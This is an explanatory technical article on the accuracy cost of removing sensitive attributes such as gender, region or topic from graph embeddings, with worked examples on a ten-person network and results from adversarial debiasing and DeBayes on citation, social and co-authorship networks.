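# The accuracy cost of debiasing graph embeddings in citation, social and collaboration networks

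## Graph embeddings, sensitive attributes and how debiasing is measured

A graph embedding represents each node of a network as a vector, a list of numbers computed from the network's connections and sometimes from node features. The nodes may be people, scientific papers or authors, and the edges may be friendships, citations or joint publications. Most machine-learning models take vectors as input, so embeddings let them use network data. A social platform can use the same embeddings to suggest new friends and to predict users' interests.

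These vectors often carry information about a sensitive attribute, a property such as gender, region or continent on which predictions should not depend. A friend-suggestion system that uses the vectors may then suggest mostly people from the user's own group. Debiasing is any change to the data, training or output meant to reduce the sensitive attribute's influence. Laclau, Largeron and Choudhary (2022), in *A Survey on Fairness for Machine Learning on Graphs*, date the first such work on networks to 2019 and review 30 contributions.

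Debiasing can make predictions worse because the sensitive attribute usually correlates with information that is useful for prediction. The accuracy cost of a method is the original model's accuracy minus the debiased model's accuracy on the same data. If a model predicts 91% of test cases correctly before debiasing and 88% after, the accuracy cost is three percentage points.

### A network of ten people

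Suppose that a company stores the region, job and friends of ten people.

| Person | Region | Job | Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | north | teacher | Ben, Cleo, Finn |
| Ben | north | teacher | Ana, Cleo, Eva |
| Cleo | north | teacher | Ana, Ben, Dan, Gia |
| Dan | north | engineer | Cleo, Eva |
| Eva | north | engineer | Ben, Dan, Jan |
| Finn | south | teacher | Ana, Gia, Hugo |
| Gia | south | teacher | Cleo, Finn, Hugo, Jan |
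| Hugo | south | engineer | Finn, Gia, Ida |
| Ida | south | engineer | Hugo, Jan |
| Jan | south | engineer | Eva, Gia, Ida |

The company deletes the region column and trains a model on the rest. But each person's friend list is already a crude embedding of ten numbers, with 1 for each friend and 0 for everyone else. An outsider who knows where a person's friends live, perhaps from public profiles, can guess that the person lives where most of them do. In this network, that guess is correct for all ten people. A shorter vector that preserves who is close to whom will tend to preserve region too.

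The tendency of similar nodes to connect is called homophily. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, measure it as a share of edges. With $E$ for the set of edges, $s_u$ for the sensitive attribute of node $u$ and $y_u$ for its label in the prediction task, attribute homophily and label homophily are

$$h_{\text{attr}}=\frac{|\{(u,v)\in E: s_u=s_v\}|}{|E|},\qquad h_{\text{label}}=\frac{|\{(u,v)\in E: y_u=y_v\}|}{|E|}.$$

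The ten people have 15 friendships. Six join two northerners, six join two southerners, and three cross the regions (Ana–Finn, Cleo–Gia and Eva–Jan), so attribute homophily is 12/15 = 0.80. If job is the label, six friendships join two teachers and four join two engineers, so label homophily is 10/15 = 0.67. Friends are a poorer guide to job than to region. The majority rule predicts seven people's jobs correctly, ties on Dan and Gia, and is wrong for Hugo.

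A raw share can mislead when one group is much larger than the other. If 90% of nodes belong to one group and edges form at random, attribute homophily is already about 0.82. The assortative mixing coefficient, which Laclau and colleagues recommend for judging the bias in a network's structure, corrects for this. In an undirected network it equals

$$r=\frac{h_{\text{attr}}-h_0}{1-h_0},$$

where $h_0$ is the homophily to expect by chance, the sum of the squared shares of edge ends that each group holds. Here each region holds half of the edge ends, so $h_0$ is 0.50 and $r$ is 0.60. For job, the same calculation gives about 0.32. Laclau and colleagues plot embeddings of two artificial networks to show the effect. At $r$ = 0.51 the two groups form separate clouds of points, and at $r$ = 0.04 they mix.

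The same thing happens in real networks. In *DeBayes*, Buyl and De Bie (2020) embed a network of US political blogs in two dimensions, using only the hyperlinks between them. The embedding separates liberal from conservative blogs, although the program never had access to their political leaning. They note that deleting the sensitive attribute avoids disparate treatment, the direct use of a protected trait, but does not prevent disparate impact, where outcomes still fall unevenly on the groups.

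Embeddings reveal some attributes more than others. In *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding*, Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020) gave an attacker the embeddings of a social network and the true attributes of some of its users, then trained classifiers to predict the attribute for the others. On LastFM, a music network, the classifiers predicted users' location, out of 18 possibilities, with F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.83 (F1 combines precision and recall; 1 is perfect). On Facebook they predicted gender with scores of only 0.57 to 0.61. The Facebook data had three gender categories and the paper reports no baseline, so the gender predictions may be only slightly better than guessing. The gap suggests that friendships on LastFM follow location much more closely than friendships on Facebook follow gender. When the attacker knew the attributes of half the users instead of 30%, the LastFM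 scores rose to between 0.83 and 0.86 and the Facebook scores barely changed.

### Two ways to compute an embedding

Random-walk methods such as DeepWalk and node2vec borrow a technique from language processing. They take many walks from every node, moving to a random neighbour at each step and recording the sequence of nodes. They then treat each walk as a sentence and each node as a word, and run SkipGram, an algorithm that gives similar vectors to words that occur near each other. DeepWalk uses plain walks, while node2vec steers them to mix exploration close to the starting point with exploration further away. Neither needs labels or node features, so one set of vectors can serve several tasks. The walks carry homophily into the vectors. A long plain walk uses every edge equally often, so in the ten-person network 80% of steps stay within a region, and people from the same region often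 appear in the same walks.

A graph neural network (GNN) usually starts from node features, such as the words in a paper's abstract. In each layer, it replaces a node's vector with a weighted average of that vector and its neighbours' vectors, and applies a learned transformation. This is called message passing. After two layers, the vector also reflects the neighbours of the node's neighbours. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks*, explain that message passing makes connected nodes more alike, so it increases the differences between sensitive groups when most edges connect nodes in the same group.

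Whether it does so in a given network depends on two opposing effects. Averaging pulls the groups' mean vectors together, because some neighbours belong to the other group, but it also shrinks the scatter within each group, which makes the groups easier to tell apart. Jiang and colleagues prove for a class of random networks that bias grows if

$$(\nu_1-\nu_2)^2\,\min(\zeta_1,\zeta_2)>1.$$

The first factor contains the fraction of the distance between the group means that survives one round of averaging. The second is roughly the number of nodes in each average. In a large network with two equal groups and an attribute homophily of 0.80, the surviving fraction is about 0.6, so an average over three nodes is enough. At a homophily of 0.60, the fraction drops to 0.2 and the average must cover more than 25 nodes. These thresholds are only a rough guide for real data, because the proof assumes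 that features follow a normal distribution within each group and measures bias by an upper bound on the information about the attribute in the vectors.

### Link prediction and node classification

Most of the experiments test link prediction or node classification. Link prediction estimates whether two nodes are, or will be, connected, as in friend suggestions. A common method multiplies the two nodes' embeddings entry by entry, adds up the results (the dot product) and converts the sum into a probability. Another trains a classifier on pairs of embeddings. To test link prediction, Buyl and De Bie hide about 20% of the edges, add an equal number of unconnected pairs, and check how well the model distinguishes the hidden edges from the unconnected pairs. Node classification predicts a label for each node, such as a user's field of work, after training on nodes whose labels are known.

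A downstream classifier is a model trained on finished embeddings, either for one of the two tasks or to recover the sensitive attribute. Many GNNs instead learn the embedding and the prediction together.

Studies report either accuracy, the share of correct predictions, or AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

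### Measures of bias

Representation bias applies to the embeddings themselves. It is the success of a classifier that predicts the sensitive attribute from them, compared with chance. Two versions are in use, on different scales. Buyl and De Bie take the AUC for telling each group from all the others and average over groups in proportion to their size:

$$RB_{\text{AUC}}=\sum_{s}\frac{|V_s|}{|V|}\,\text{AUC}_s,$$

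where $V_s$ is the set of nodes in group $s$ and $V$ the set of all nodes. Their printed formula has $1/|V_s|$ as the weight, but their text describes weights proportional to group size, and only then does chance come out at 0.5.

Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues (2021), in *FairDrop*, use balanced accuracy instead, the plain average of the accuracies within the groups:

$$RB_{\text{acc}}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\text{accuracy}_s,$$

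where $|S|$ is the number of groups. Here, too, the printed formula differs, since it weights groups by size. That would give ordinary accuracy. But several of their scores on a network with five groups are exactly 20.0%, which fits equal weights: a classifier that assigns everybody to one group is right about that group and wrong about the other four. On this scale chance is 50% for two groups, 20% for five and 14% for seven. A score of 50% means complete success if the attribute is a two-valued gender and substantial leakage if it is one of five continents.

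The other measures apply to predictions. For node classification with two groups, the demographic parity gap is the difference in the rate of positive predictions:

$$\Delta_{\text{DP}}=\left|P(\hat y=1\mid s=0)-P(\hat y=1\mid s=1)\right|.$$

If "engineer" is the positive prediction in the ten-person network, a model that gets every job right predicts that two of the five northerners and three of the five southerners are engineers. Even perfect predictions therefore have a gap of 0.20.

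Some papers, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, compare average predicted probabilities instead of rates of positive predictions. These two measures can give very different results. If a model gives every northerner a probability of 0.51 and every southerner 0.49, the gap in average probabilities is 0.02, but the gap in positive prediction rates with a cut-off of 0.5 is 1.

The equal opportunity gap looks only at true positives, here the people who really are engineers:

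$$\Delta_{\text{EO}}=\left|\text{TPR}_0-\text{TPR}_1\right|,$$

where $\text{TPR}_s$ is the true positive rate in group $s$, the share of the group's real positives that the model predicts as positive. A perfect model scores 0 on this measure. The abbreviation EO is ambiguous, because Spinelli and colleagues use it for equalised odds, a stricter measure that takes the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates.

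A link involves two people and so two sensitive attributes. The usual solution sorts pairs into those from the same group and those from different groups. This gives the dyadic parity gap:

$$\Delta_{\text{dyadic}}=\left|P(\hat y_{uv}=1\mid s_u=s_v)-P(\hat y_{uv}=1\mid s_u\neq s_v)\right|.$$

The equal opportunity gap also extends to links, with real edges taking the place of real engineers. The ten people form 45 pairs, 20 within a region and 25 across regions. A perfect link predictor marks 12 of the 20 and 3 of the 25 as linked, so its dyadic parity gap is 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48. Its equal opportunity gap is 0 because it finds every real edge in both groups.

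The dyadic parity gap also depends on which pairs are included. On a test set with all 15 friendships and a random half of the 30 unconnected pairs, the same perfect predictor has an expected gap of about 0.54. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues, 2026) computes the gap only among a model's top-ranked pairs, which changes it again. Dyadic parity gaps from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even on the same network.

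Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025) show in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* that sorting pairs into only two kinds, same-group and mixed, can also hide a difference. Suppose a model gives north–north pairs an average score of 0.9, south–south pairs 0.1 and mixed pairs 0.5. If each region has ten internal pairs, same-region pairs also average 0.5 and the dyadic parity gap is 0, although southerners are almost never suggested to each other. Oldenburg and colleagues reproduced this weakness in their own experiments. Buyl and De Bie avoid it by comparing every kind of pair with every other and reporting the largest difference, which here is 0.8. That measure gets harder to satisfy as the number of groups grows, since seven groups produce 28 kinds of pair. None of these gaps reflects the order of a recommendation list, which rank-aware measures capture.

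### Three aims that papers run together

A debiasing method can aim to produce embeddings from which nobody can recover the sensitive attribute. Representation bias measures this. A method can also aim for predictions with equal rates across groups, measured by the parity gaps, or for predictions with equal error rates across groups. The equal opportunity gap measures only part of this last goal, because it compares only true positive rates.

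Equal prediction rates and equal error rates conflict when the groups differ. In the ten-person network, a perfect model makes no errors in either region, yet it predicts "engineer" more often in the south. To equalise the prediction rates, it must misclassify at least one person. If it called Hugo a teacher, both regions would have two predicted engineers, but the model would find all the northern engineers and only two of the three southern ones, for an equal opportunity gap of 0.33. If it called Ana an engineer instead, the equal opportunity gap would stay at 0, but the false positive rate would be one in three among northern teachers and zero among southern ones. Either way, accuracy falls by ten percentage points, which illustrates a general lower bound on error. Buyl and De Bie make the same objection to demographic parity for links, because an ideal predictor violates it if one group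 has more connections among its own members.

If no classifier of any kind could recover region from the embeddings, a node classifier that used only the embeddings would have equal rates in both regions. In practice, researchers test one or a few classifiers, and the failure of those to recover region does not guarantee equal rates. For example, two-dimensional embeddings could place half of the northerners at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), and divide the southerners equally between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Logistic regression, which separates groups along a single direction, would have an AUC of 0.5 for region. But a link predictor that connects people whose embeddings have a dot product above 1 would link about half of all same-region pairs and no mixed pairs.

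Equal group averages also give only a partial guarantee. Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the demographic parity gap that falls as the average embeddings of the two groups get closer. The bound also depends on how far individual nodes' features are from the overall mean, and this second term remains when the group averages are equal, so equal averages don't force the gap to zero.

Mattos and colleagues argue that fair node embeddings do not lead to fair link predictions, partly because standard GNNs give nearly identical vectors to nodes in similar surroundings and so cannot always tell one kind of pair from another. Buyl and De Bie's method combines the embeddings with separate background estimates of how likely each link is, and bias in those estimates would affect the predictions even if the embeddings contained none.

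### Where a method can intervene

Debiasing methods differ in the stage at which they act. Some change the input graph before or while the model learns from it. FairDrop, for example, randomly deletes edges in every round of training, removing those within a group more often than those between groups. Other methods change the training. DeBayes supplies the group pattern as background knowledge so that the embedding does not have to encode it, and adversarial methods train the embedding against a second model that predicts the sensitive attribute from it. Others correct the output, such as the method of Mattos and colleagues, which re-ranks suggested links until each kind of pair has roughly the same share as in the original network.

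The stage at which a method intervenes limits what it can achieve. Correcting the output leaves the embeddings unchanged, so anyone who obtains them can still infer the sensitive attribute, and measured representation bias does not improve. Buyl and De Bie also cite earlier theoretical work to warn that relying on output corrections alone can greatly reduce accuracy. Changes to the graph or to training can alter the embeddings, so any reduction in bias and any loss of accuracy carry over to every later use of them.

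### The networks and their sensitive attributes

Most experiments reuse a few public networks of three types. The Pokec figures below come from Jiang and colleagues, and the others come from Spinelli and colleagues.

| Network | Type | Nodes | Edges | Usual sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | citation | 2,810 | 7,981 | paper topic (7) |
| Citeseer | citation | 2,110 | 3,668 | paper topic (6) |
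| PubMed | citation | 19,717 | 44,324 | paper topic (3) |
| Facebook | social | 4,039 | 88,234 | gender (2) |
| Pokec-n | social | 66,569 | 1,034,094 | region or gender (2) |
| Pokec-z | social | 67,796 | 1,235,916 | region or gender (2) |
| DBLP | collaboration | 3,980 | 6,965 | continent (5) |

In the citation networks, the nodes are scientific papers, usually with a list of the words they contain, and the sensitive attribute is the paper's topic. Inferring a paper's topic harms nobody, so topic is only a stand-in for a truly sensitive attribute such as gender. Researchers use these networks because they are public, small and strongly homophilous. However, topic is one of the main reasons why one paper cites another, so a method that hides it also removes some of the best evidence for predicting citations. A large loss of accuracy on Cora therefore need not carry over to hiding gender in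 a friendship network. Versions of the datasets also differ. The Citeseer that Duddu and colleagues describe has 3,312 papers and 4,732 citations, well above the numbers in the table.

The Facebook social network data combine the friend circles of several users, with pseudonyms in place of names. The usual sensitive attribute is gender. This network is by far the densest of the smaller ones, with about 44 friends per person, compared with three or four links per node in Citeseer and DBLP.

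Pokec is a Slovak social network, from which researchers drew two samples by province, Pokec-n and Pokec-z. The typical task is to predict a user's field of work, and the sensitive attribute may be region, gender or, in some experiments, age. When it is region, attribute homophily is 95.30% in Pokec-n and 95.06% in Pokec-z, while label homophily is 73.23% and 71.16%, so a user's friendships reveal region more reliably than field of work. Papers do not always make clear which attribute they used. Oldenburg and colleagues found that the text, tables and code of *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* switch between gender and region for Pokec, so they had to choose one for their reproduction and used gender.

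The usual collaboration network comes from DBLP, a computer science bibliography. Buyl and De Bie built it from papers at eight machine-learning and data-mining venues, linking two authors if they had written a paper together. The sensitive attribute is the continent of the author's institution, which may not be where the author comes from. Buyl and De Bie left out Africa and Antarctica because too few authors worked there, so the experiments on this network don't measure how debiasing affects the smallest groups.

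## Why removing sensitive information can lower accuracy

In the ten-person network, more southerners than northerners are engineers, so a perfect predictor of jobs must label more southerners as engineers. A classifier cannot do this reliably from embeddings that contain no information about region. *Information Obfuscation of Graph Neural Networks* (Liao, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for removing a chosen attribute from a GNN's embeddings and proves a lower bound on the resulting prediction error.

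### A contest between encoder and adversary

Liao and colleagues assume an attacker who obtains the embeddings, for example by intercepting them on the way to a server, but cannot see the GNN that produced them. To defend against this attacker, they train three models together. The encoder $g$ is a GNN that computes the embeddings $Z$. The task predictor $t$ uses $Z$ to predict the label $y$. The adversary $f$ stands in for the attacker and uses $Z$ to guess the sensitive attribute $s$. Training looks for a solution to

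$$\min_{g,\,t}\;\max_{f}\;\;\varepsilon_y(t(Z))-\lambda\,\varepsilon_s(f(Z)),$$

where $\varepsilon_y$ and $\varepsilon_s$ are the errors of the task predictor and the adversary. Both are cross-entropies, penalties that grow as a model gives less probability to the true answer. The adversary raises the whole expression by making its own error small. The encoder lowers it by keeping the task error small and the adversary's error large. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the second aim counts, and $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary training.

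Training alternates between two kinds of update. One adjusts the adversary to guess the attribute better and the encoder to make guessing harder. The other adjusts the encoder and the task predictor to predict the label better.

This contest can be unstable, so Liao and colleagues also tried a variant that trains the encoder to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' embeddings. This is the smallest average distance that one group's embeddings would have to move to match the other group's distribution.

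### The lower bound

Theorem 1 of the paper relates the task errors to what an attacker could still learn. It covers two groups and a yes-or-no label:

$$\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1\;\ge\; d-L\,W_1(Z_0,Z_1)\;\ge\; d-2RL\cdot\text{Adv}.$$

- $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$ are the task predictor's cross-entropy errors in groups 0 and 1.
- $d=|P(y=1\mid s=0)-P(y=1\mid s=1)|$ is the difference between the groups' true rates of positive labels.
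- $W_1(Z_0,Z_1)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' embeddings.
- $L$ limits how fast the prediction can change: moving an embedding by a distance $x$ changes the output by at most $Lx$.
- $R$ is the greatest length that an embedding can have.
- $\text{Adv}$ is the advantage of the best possible attacker, the largest value of $|P(f(Z)=1\mid s=1)-P(f(Z)=1\mid s=0)|$ over all yes-or-no guessing rules $f$. An attacker that labels 70% of women and 30% of men as women has an advantage of 0.4.

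Corollary 2 turns this into a limit on the overall error. If $\alpha$ is the share of nodes in group 0, then

$$\varepsilon_y\;\ge\;\min(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\bigl(d-L\,W_1(Z_0,Z_1)\bigr)\;\ge\;\min(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\bigl(d-2RL\cdot\text{Adv}\bigr).$$

As the attacker's advantage shrinks, the lower limit rises towards $d$, or towards $\min(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,d$ for the overall error. If the label and the attribute are independent, $d$ is 0 and the theorem does not guarantee any loss of accuracy. The limit also depends on the constants $R$ and $L$. With $R=L=1$ and $d=0.2$, the last expression in Theorem 1 is already 0 at an advantage of 0.1, so in this case the theorem guarantees a loss only when removal is nearly complete.

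A simpler version counts wrong answers instead of cross-entropy. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved it for data of any kind. Suppose the true shares of positives are $p_0$ and $p_1$, and the model predicts "positive" at the same rate $q$ in both groups. In group 0, the share of false negatives minus the share of false positives equals $p_0-q$. The error rate is the sum of those two shares, so it is at least $|p_0-q|$. The same reasoning holds in group 1, and therefore

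$$\text{err}_0+\text{err}_1\;\ge\;|p_0-q|+|q-p_1|\;\ge\;|p_0-p_1|=d.$$

No algorithm can avoid this, whatever its embeddings look like. In the ten-person network, $d$ is 0.2 and the regions are the same size, so the overall error is at least 10%. This matches the one mistake in the earlier example.

Few methods reach exact parity. Zhao and Gordon show that a demographic parity gap of $\Delta_{\text{DP}}$ lowers the limit to $d-\Delta_{\text{DP}}$.

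The limit applies to the debiased model's total error, whereas the accuracy cost is the difference between that error and the untreated model's. A model that already makes many mistakes may therefore be able to reach parity without making many more. Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial debiasing on US census records, predicting whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The true rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, and women made up about a third of the sample, so exact parity requires an overall error of at least 6.4%. The untreated model's error was already 15.7%.

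| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| none | 15.7% | 0.189 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.028 |

Most of the gap disappeared with a drop in accuracy of 0.9 percentage points. The heaviest weight lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and barely reduced the gap further. Neither figure could have been predicted from the bound.

### Pairs of nodes as the unit

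The same argument applies to link prediction if each example is a pair of nodes. The label is whether the pair has an edge, and the two groups are pairs whose nodes have the same sensitive attribute value and pairs whose nodes have different values.

In a large, sparse network with two equal groups and an attribute homophily of 0.80, a test set of 20 edges and 20 non-edges has about 16 edges that join members of the same group. It also has about 10 same-group non-edges, because non-edges are close to random pairs. Of the 26 same-group pairs, 16 are edges (62%), and of the 14 mixed pairs, 4 are edges (29%). The difference $d$ between these rates is 0.33. Mixed pairs make up 35% of the test set, so under exact parity the overall error is at least 0.35 × 0.33, or about 11.5%.

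In general, let $h$ be the attribute homophily and $u$ the share of test non-edges that fall within a group. When $h$ is larger than $u$,

$$d=\frac{h-u}{(h+u)(2-h-u)},\qquad \text{err}\;\ge\;\frac{h-u}{2\max(h+u,\;2-h-u)}.$$

*On Dyadic Fairness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists the edge counts and densities needed to apply the formula to real networks. UNC28 and Oklahoma97 are friendship networks from two US universities. The figures below are illustrations calculated from the formula, not measured losses in accuracy.

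| Network and attribute | $h$ | $u$ | $d$ | Lowest overall error at exact parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups, weak homophily | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1% |
| UNC28, gender | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 2% |
| Oklahoma97, gender | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 6% |
| Two equal groups, strong homophily | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 11.5% |
| PubMed, topic | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 18% |
| Seven groups, strong homophily | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 30% |
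| Cora, topic | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 31% |

The number of groups matters as well as homophily. Random pairs share a group much less often with seven groups than with two, so a homophily of 0.80 is much further from chance with seven. By this calculation, hiding the topics of papers in Cora is much harder than hiding students' gender.

The only measured result for UNC28 is consistent with a low minimum accuracy loss, but it is far from a test of it. Li and colleagues changed the weights of existing edges during training, which reduced the gap in average scores from 0.022 to 0.015. AUC fell from 0.876 to 0.870, about as much as it varied between runs.

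These error floors depend heavily on the test set. If the test covered every pair of papers in Cora, only 0.65% of same-topic pairs and 0.03% of mixed pairs would be edges, and the floor would drop to about 0.1%. A useless model that predicts no links would reach exact parity with an error of 0.14%. Allowing a dyadic parity gap of 0.10 also lowers the floor, from 11.5% to 8% in the 40-pair example.

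The floor applies to yes-or-no predictions, but not to AUC when researchers measure the gap in average scores. Suppose a model scores the 16 same-group edges at 0.46, the 4 mixed edges at 1 and every non-edge at 0. Same-group and mixed pairs then both average about 0.29, so the gap is 0. Every edge still ranks above every non-edge, so AUC is a perfect 1.

The errors can also fall unevenly. In the 40-pair example, the way to reach parity with the fewest errors is to predict every same-group pair correctly and add four or five false links between the groups. All the errors are then on mixed pairs, and a third of those pairs are predicted wrongly. *On Dyadic Fairness* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a commentary on the work of Li and colleagues, describes a worse case. A model could predict same-group links accurately and mixed links at random, and still satisfy parity if it predicted links at the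 same rate for both.

### Clean embeddings and unequal pairs

Liao and colleagues' method tries to make each node's embedding independent of that node's sensitive attribute, but this does not necessarily equalise predictions across pairs of nodes.

Suppose everyone in the network above has one of two hobbies, each region is split evenly between them, and only people with the same hobby become friends. An embedding that records only hobby reveals nothing about region. A link predictor that uses it connects everyone who shares a hobby. It therefore links half of all possible same-region pairs and half of all possible cross-region pairs, which is exact parity.

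The test set gives a different result. The predictor finds all 20 edges and wrongly links half of the 20 non-edges. It therefore predicts links for 21 of the 26 same-region pairs (81%) and 9 of the 14 mixed pairs (64%). The dyadic parity gap is 0.17, although the embeddings contain no information about region. The gap arises because the test set oversamples edges, and most edges lie within a region.

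In this example, removing region from the embeddings lowers accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points and reduces the dyadic parity gap from 0.81 to 0.17. A predictor that uses both hobby and region does best by linking only people who share both. It misses the 4 mixed edges and wrongly links 5 same-region pairs, for an error of 22.5%, compared with 25% for the predictor that uses only hobby. The 11.5% floor applies to the total error of a model with no gap on this test set, not to the accuracy lost by removing region.

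Existing guarantees for links are also restricted to random pairs. Li and colleagues prove that if the mean embeddings of two groups are at most $\delta$ apart, the average scores of same-group and mixed pairs differ by at most $Q\lVert\Sigma\rVert\delta$. Here $Q$ is the greatest length of an embedding and $\Sigma$ is the matrix the model uses to multiply two embeddings into a score. The proof assumes that both nodes are drawn uniformly from the whole network, and it applies to raw scores, before the model converts them into probabilities.

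*FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) extends the result to probabilities. Equal group means are not enough here either, because the bound also depends on the spread of embeddings within each group. Like the earlier result, this one averages over uniformly drawn pairs, while the paper's link prediction task uses existing edges and a sample of non-edges. Neither result guarantees a small gap on such a test set.

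### When the recorded links are biased

All these calculations assume that the recorded labels are correct. If past discrimination shaped the labels, a model that departs from them may be closer to the truth. *ABCFair* (2024) compared fairness methods on a school performance dataset with both biased and unbiased labels, training the methods on the biased ones. As fairness increased, accuracy fell when measured against the biased labels but rose when measured against the unbiased labels.

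According to *How to be fair?* (2024), Wick and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by adding artificial bias to data. But nearly all the fairness methods they tried failed when the bias affected which cases entered the dataset rather than their labels.

Social networks can have both problems. A platform records friendships that formed partly because it suggested them, and has no record of those it failed to suggest. *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (2026) separates homophily that comes from people's own preferences from homophily that algorithms amplify. Suppose that recorded homophily is 0.80 in a network with two equal groups, but would have been 0.60 without the platform's suggestions. The floor is about 4.5% instead of 11.5% when measured against the links people would have formed by themselves. Researchers rarely know what homophily would have been without the suggestions,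 so they cannot tell how much of a measured drop in accuracy is a real loss. The objection is weaker for citation networks, where papers on the same topic have good reasons to cite each other.

### Results on film ratings and citations

Liao and colleagues ran their main experiment on MovieLens-1M, a network in which about a million ratings link 6,040 users to the films they rated. The task was to predict ratings, while attackers tried to infer each user's gender, age and occupation from the embeddings. Task performance is measured by the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the predicted ratings, so lower is better. The table compares ordinary training with training at $\lambda=0.5$ for two GNN designs, ChebNet and GraphSAGE.

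| GNN and variant | Gender AUC, before → after | RMSE, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChebNet, original | 0.707 → 0.642 | 0.852 → 0.881 |
| ChebNet, Wasserstein | 0.707 → 0.605 | 0.852 → 0.872 |
| GraphSAGE, original | 0.735 → 0.680 | 0.849 → 0.866 |
| GraphSAGE, Wasserstein | 0.734 → 0.715 | 0.849 → 0.893 |

The first row matches the paper's summary that the gender attacker's AUC fell by 10% and task performance by only 3%. The 10% figure understates the change, because the attacker's advantage over chance fell by about a third, from 0.207 to 0.142, though most of the leak remained.

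Bringing the attacker close to chance increased the prediction error much more. With a heavier penalty, the Wasserstein variant of GraphSAGE lowered the attacker's score to 0.516, but RMSE rose to 0.970, 14% above the untreated model. The original variant of ChebNet lowered the attacker's score to 0.532, while RMSE rose 50% to 1.280.

Attackers could also learn about a user from the embeddings of neighbouring nodes, because message passing spreads information along edges. Training the adversary on neighbours' embeddings reduced this leak, but at low values of $\lambda$ it gave less protection against attackers who had the user's own embedding.

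The citation networks show a much harsher trade-off. The task was to predict citations, and the attacker tried to recover each paper's topic. These are the results on Citeseer for the original variant with two other GNN designs, GCN and GAT:

| $\lambda$ | GCN: link AUC | GCN: attacker's F1 | GAT: link AUC | GAT: attacker's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.867 | 0.785 | 0.896 | 0.789 |
| 1 | 0.694 | 0.731 | 0.553 | 0.273 |
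| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.652 | 0.505 | 0.168 |

Topic prediction and link prediction both failed with GAT, but with GCN, link prediction fell to chance while the attacker could still recover topics with an F1 score of 0.652. The lower bound doesn't explain the drop with GCN, because it guarantees errors only when the attribute has been almost completely removed. Unstable training is a more likely cause. Liao and colleagues report that the original variant was unstable on Cora, and that GNN training and task performance both became unstable on MovieLens once $\lambda$ exceeded 10.

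On PubMed, GCN's link AUC fell from 0.959 to 0.818 as $\lambda$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95, while the attacker's score fell only from 0.800 to 0.762. Liao and colleagues describe the loss of task performance across their datasets as rather minor. That description fits MovieLens at $\lambda=0.5$ but not these results. They give no figures for an untreated model on either citation network, so the full loss of accuracy there is unknown.

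## DeBayes on a co-authorship network

In the adversarial experiments on Citeseer, link prediction could fall to chance while an attacker still recovered many of the topics. In July 2020, Buyl and De Bie published DeBayes, a method for debiasing embeddings without an adversary. It stores the group pattern in a separate part of the model and replaces that part before predicting links. Their test on the DBLP co-authorship network is an early measurement of how much accuracy debiasing loses.

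### A prior and an embedding

DeBayes builds on conditional network embedding (CNE), which Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie (2018) introduced in *Conditional Network Embeddings*. The first of CNE's two parts is a prior, which gives each pair of nodes $i$ and $j$ a link probability $P_{ij}$ before any embedding exists. It usually reflects only how many links each node has, so two authors with many co-authors get a higher probability than two authors with few. Of all the distributions that match these link counts on average, CNE uses the one with maximum entropy, which assumes the least about everything else.

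The second part is the embedding. CNE assumes that the distances between linked nodes follow a half-normal distribution, the positive half of a bell curve, with spread $\sigma_1$. For unlinked nodes the spread is $\sigma_2$, which is larger. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of a link between two nodes at distance $d_{ij}$:

$$\frac{P(\text{link})}{P(\text{no link})}=\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2}\Bigl(\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}\Bigr)\right).$$

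The first factor comes from the prior and the rest from the embedding. Training adjusts the vectors to make the observed network as probable as possible. If the prior already makes a link likely, the two nodes' vectors don't need to be especially close.

A more detailed prior can improve predictions. In a network from a student database, where links depend heavily on node types, Kang and colleagues added the link densities between blocks of nodes to the prior, and AUC rose from 0.944 to 0.983.

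### Training with one prior, predicting with another

DeBayes trains the embedding with what Buyl and De Bie call a biased prior, which matches each node's number of links to each sensitive group. For an author with four European co-authors and one Asian co-author, the expected number of links under this prior is four to European authors and one to Asian authors. After training, DeBayes discards this prior and combines the vectors with an "oblivious" prior, which matches only each node's total number of links.

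The ten-person network shows this effect with priors that contain only average link rates. Friendships join 60% of same-region pairs, 12% of mixed pairs and 33% of all pairs. Suppose all pairs of a kind are equally far apart, with $\sigma_1=1$ and $\sigma_2=16$. If training uses a prior of 33% for every pair, the embedding can reproduce the true rates only by placing same-region pairs about 1.8 apart and mixed pairs about 2.9 apart, so it encodes region. If training uses priors of 60% and 12% instead, both kinds of pair can be about 2.4 apart. Prediction then uses the 33% prior for every pair, and the regional difference disappears.

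The separation of liberal and conservative blogs described earlier comes from training with the oblivious prior. When Buyl and De Bie train on the same hyperlinks with the biased prior, the two groups mix.

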